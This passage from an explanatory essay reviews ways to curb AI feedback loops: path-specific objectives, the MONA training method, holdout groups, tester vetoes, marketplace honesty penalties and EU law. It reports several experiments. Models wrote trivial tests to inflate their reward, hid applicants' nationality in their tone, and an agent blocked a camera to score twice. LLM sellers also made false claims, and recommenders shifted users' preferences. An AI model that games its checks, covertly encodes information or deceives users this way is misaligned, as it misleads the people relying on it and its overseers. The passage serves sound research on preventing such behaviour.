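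### Removing credit for changing the user

Even with a better reward, a system can still learn to steer people, because changing them may be the easiest way to increase its reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) suggest a training objective that doesn't count reward gained that way. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it, as with users' preferences.

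Ordinary training looks for the action *a* with the highest expected reward, including whatever *a* does to the delicate state *Z*:

maximise U(a, Z(a))

A path-specific objective replaces the second part with the state that would have followed from some default action *d*:

maximise U(a, Z(d))

In the researchers' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them to get the 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, even after a push, so the short way earns nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short way, because it was never told to avoid that route.

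The same calculation applies to the recommender that earned 14 clicks instead of 12 by provoking its left-wing users. A path-specific objective would count clicks as if their chance of clicking on a left-wing article had stayed at the original 40%. Provocation would then score 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.4 = 9.6 clicks, fewer than the 12 earned without it. Unlike a penalty on preference shift, this objective doesn't lower a service's score when someone comes to love jazz, but it doesn't count the extra listening either.

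Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring recommenders as if users' preferences had not responded to them. They tested this on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where the outer loop selected recommenders for their results. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences, barely reduced accuracy, and made training less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

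Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes the system's incentive to change people on purpose, so it protects them only if ordinary good service doesn't change them for the worse. A company would also need to estimate how preferences would have developed without its recommendations. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate over more than one step, so it has to come from a simulation or from assumptions. The company also has to accept a lower measured reward, as the agent in the example does when it takes 1 instead of 10.

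### Rewarding steps before their results are known

Another way to discourage long schemes is to train each step only on its own reward. Such a system would be short-sighted, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add a reviewer's judgment of how useful the step is likely to be later. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for the sum of its immediate reward and all expected future rewards. MONA chooses it for

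immediate reward + approval

and the approval must not depend on what actually happens next.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. In this example, which uses invented numbers, it gets a reward of 0.9 if the tests are valid and correct, plus the share of them that its program passes. If the program passes 60% of a thorough set and 100% of a trivial set, thorough tests earn 1.5 in total and trivial ones 1.9, so ordinary training teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the 0.9 alone, so the model gains nothing by making its next task easy. If a reviewer added 0.3 for good coverage, MONA would favour thorough tests. The researchers ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and a high measured reward, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA led to a lower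 measured reward but better programs, even though its reviewer didn't check coverage.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with doubt, without naming either nationality. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information. In a third experiment, a simulated agent moving boxes learned to block a camera so that it could score twice under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

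MONA loses any good strategy that reviewers can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder and later thought was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think monitoring is a better first step for current systems, and don't recommend using MONA on them.

MONA would also be awkward to apply to products that learn from their users. In the loan experiment, reward hacking came back when the researchers based approval on the result a fixed copy of the model went on to get. Thumbs-up ratings and return visits are also results, so a company would need people or models to judge a reply before the user responds. Model judges had mixed success as filters in the experiments with simulated users. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so it would not stop a chatbot from flattering someone in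 one reply. It doesn't control the outer loop either. In the programming experiment, a company that compared the finished models by measured reward would have picked the one that cheated.

### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users who don't receive a change, or a series of changes, for months or years. Comparing them with everyone else shows effects that a short A/B test misses. The Facebook users without quality terms were one such group.

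Most short tests point in the right direction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, who largely agreed that effects rarely change from positive to negative over time. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But many large platforms run over 10,000 experiments a year, and a 5% mismatch there would affect more than 500 decisions. Reversals are also concentrated in changes to content quality, where the loop does the most damage. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their queries, which could look like engagement, but gradually came back less often. Facebook found that sending fewer notifications reduced time spent at first and increased it after a year.

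The size of an effect is harder to judge than its direction. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, about 15% of it is visible after a week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months.

Companies try to avoid waiting for long-term measures by finding short-term ones that predict them. A short-term measure can stop being a good predictor once a team starts to aim for it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60.

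Holdouts cost money and keep some people on a worse product if the change is good, so companies reserve them for major changes. Teams also usually stop a test early when a change does very well or very badly, which makes the evidence from completed tests unrepresentative. Nor does a holdout isolate its members from the loop. As in the experiments on X, they share posts and a ranking model with everyone else. If the company gave them a separate model, the test might no longer resemble what happens after launch.

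A holdout that measures only use would count a bad habit as a success for as long as it lasted. Researchers can also ask people about their lives, but this requires huge samples. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.018 standard deviations, so a larger average effect is unlikely. But if the ranking had lowered well-being by half a standard deviation for 2% of users, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations, which the survey would probably have missed.

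### Letting people block a release

Testers can sometimes notice a problem in an afternoon that would take a year to measure with a holdout. Since the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's policy has allowed testers' doubts to block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

A veto for testers will block some sound updates. Suppose a company plans 200 updates, 10 of which have a serious fault that the metrics miss. If testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the others, they block 6 faulty updates and 19 sound ones. The veto is then worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than about three times as much harm as delaying a sound one. The harm is probably that large for a chatbot that may encourage delusions, but it isn't for a new button colour, so it makes sense to use the veto mainly for changes to a system's behaviour or the quality of its content.

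How well the rule works also depends on who decides. A manager under pressure to launch could dismiss a vague objection, such as a worry about a chatbot's tone. A firmer rule would require a written answer to the objection, or give the final decision to someone whose targets don't depend on the launch. But vetoing a launch doesn't change the reward, so the next round of training can produce the same fault.

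### Penalties in a marketplace

A marketplace can't retrain the agents that sell on it, but it can make dishonesty less profitable. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers that used language models to write product listings. Even when the models were instructed to be honest, 63–80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false. The marketplace couldn't check the claims and saw only customers' complaints, some of which were mistaken.

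The researchers gave each seller a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which affected its sales, and reduced it after each round by

P = c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, τ is the complaint rate the marketplace allows without penalty, and *c* sets the overall severity. With τ at 7.5%, an honest seller with a 5% rate of mistaken complaints receives no penalty. The term λr increases the penalty per excess complaint for a trusted seller, because buyers check its claims less and so complain less often when it lies. With λ at 3.6, the penalty per excess complaint is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with no reputation.

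Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% when the marketplace forgave no complaints and 91% under a flat penalty. Of the policies the researchers compared, the rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers. But it protected buyers mainly by cutting liars' sales, and the penalty alone hardly changed how much the agents lied. The agents became more honest when their reputation fell and software also reminded them to reconsider what might have caused the fall. With a memory that kept the reminder in place, false claims fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma and 62 for Llama, the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed models.

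That reminder runs on the seller's side, so a marketplace would need to persuade or require sellers to install it. The penalty fails if buyers don't find out they were misled, or if they complain so rarely that real complaints look like noise. Agents told to exploit the forgiven margin lied too much and lost their reputation, but an agent that calculated perfectly could stay just within it and mislead about 2% of buyers. The simulation lasted only a few rounds and did not include colluding sellers.

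### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence a system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but most video recommenders and general chatbots fall outside the category. The rule clearly covers a bank's model that learns from its own biased loan decisions, but it may not cover flattery, which is not obviously a biased output. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

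The Digital Services Act addresses engagement ranking more directly. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their recommenders, pose to such things as mental health and public debate. They must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. This doesn't settle the case, and TikTok can contest the finding.

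These duties don't cover smaller platforms, and they apply to a chatbot only if regulators class it as a platform or search engine. Neither law specifies what a company should reward. A platform could therefore offer the required feed that isn't based on profiling and still train its main feed on engagement. If few people change the setting, the loop would continue much as before.
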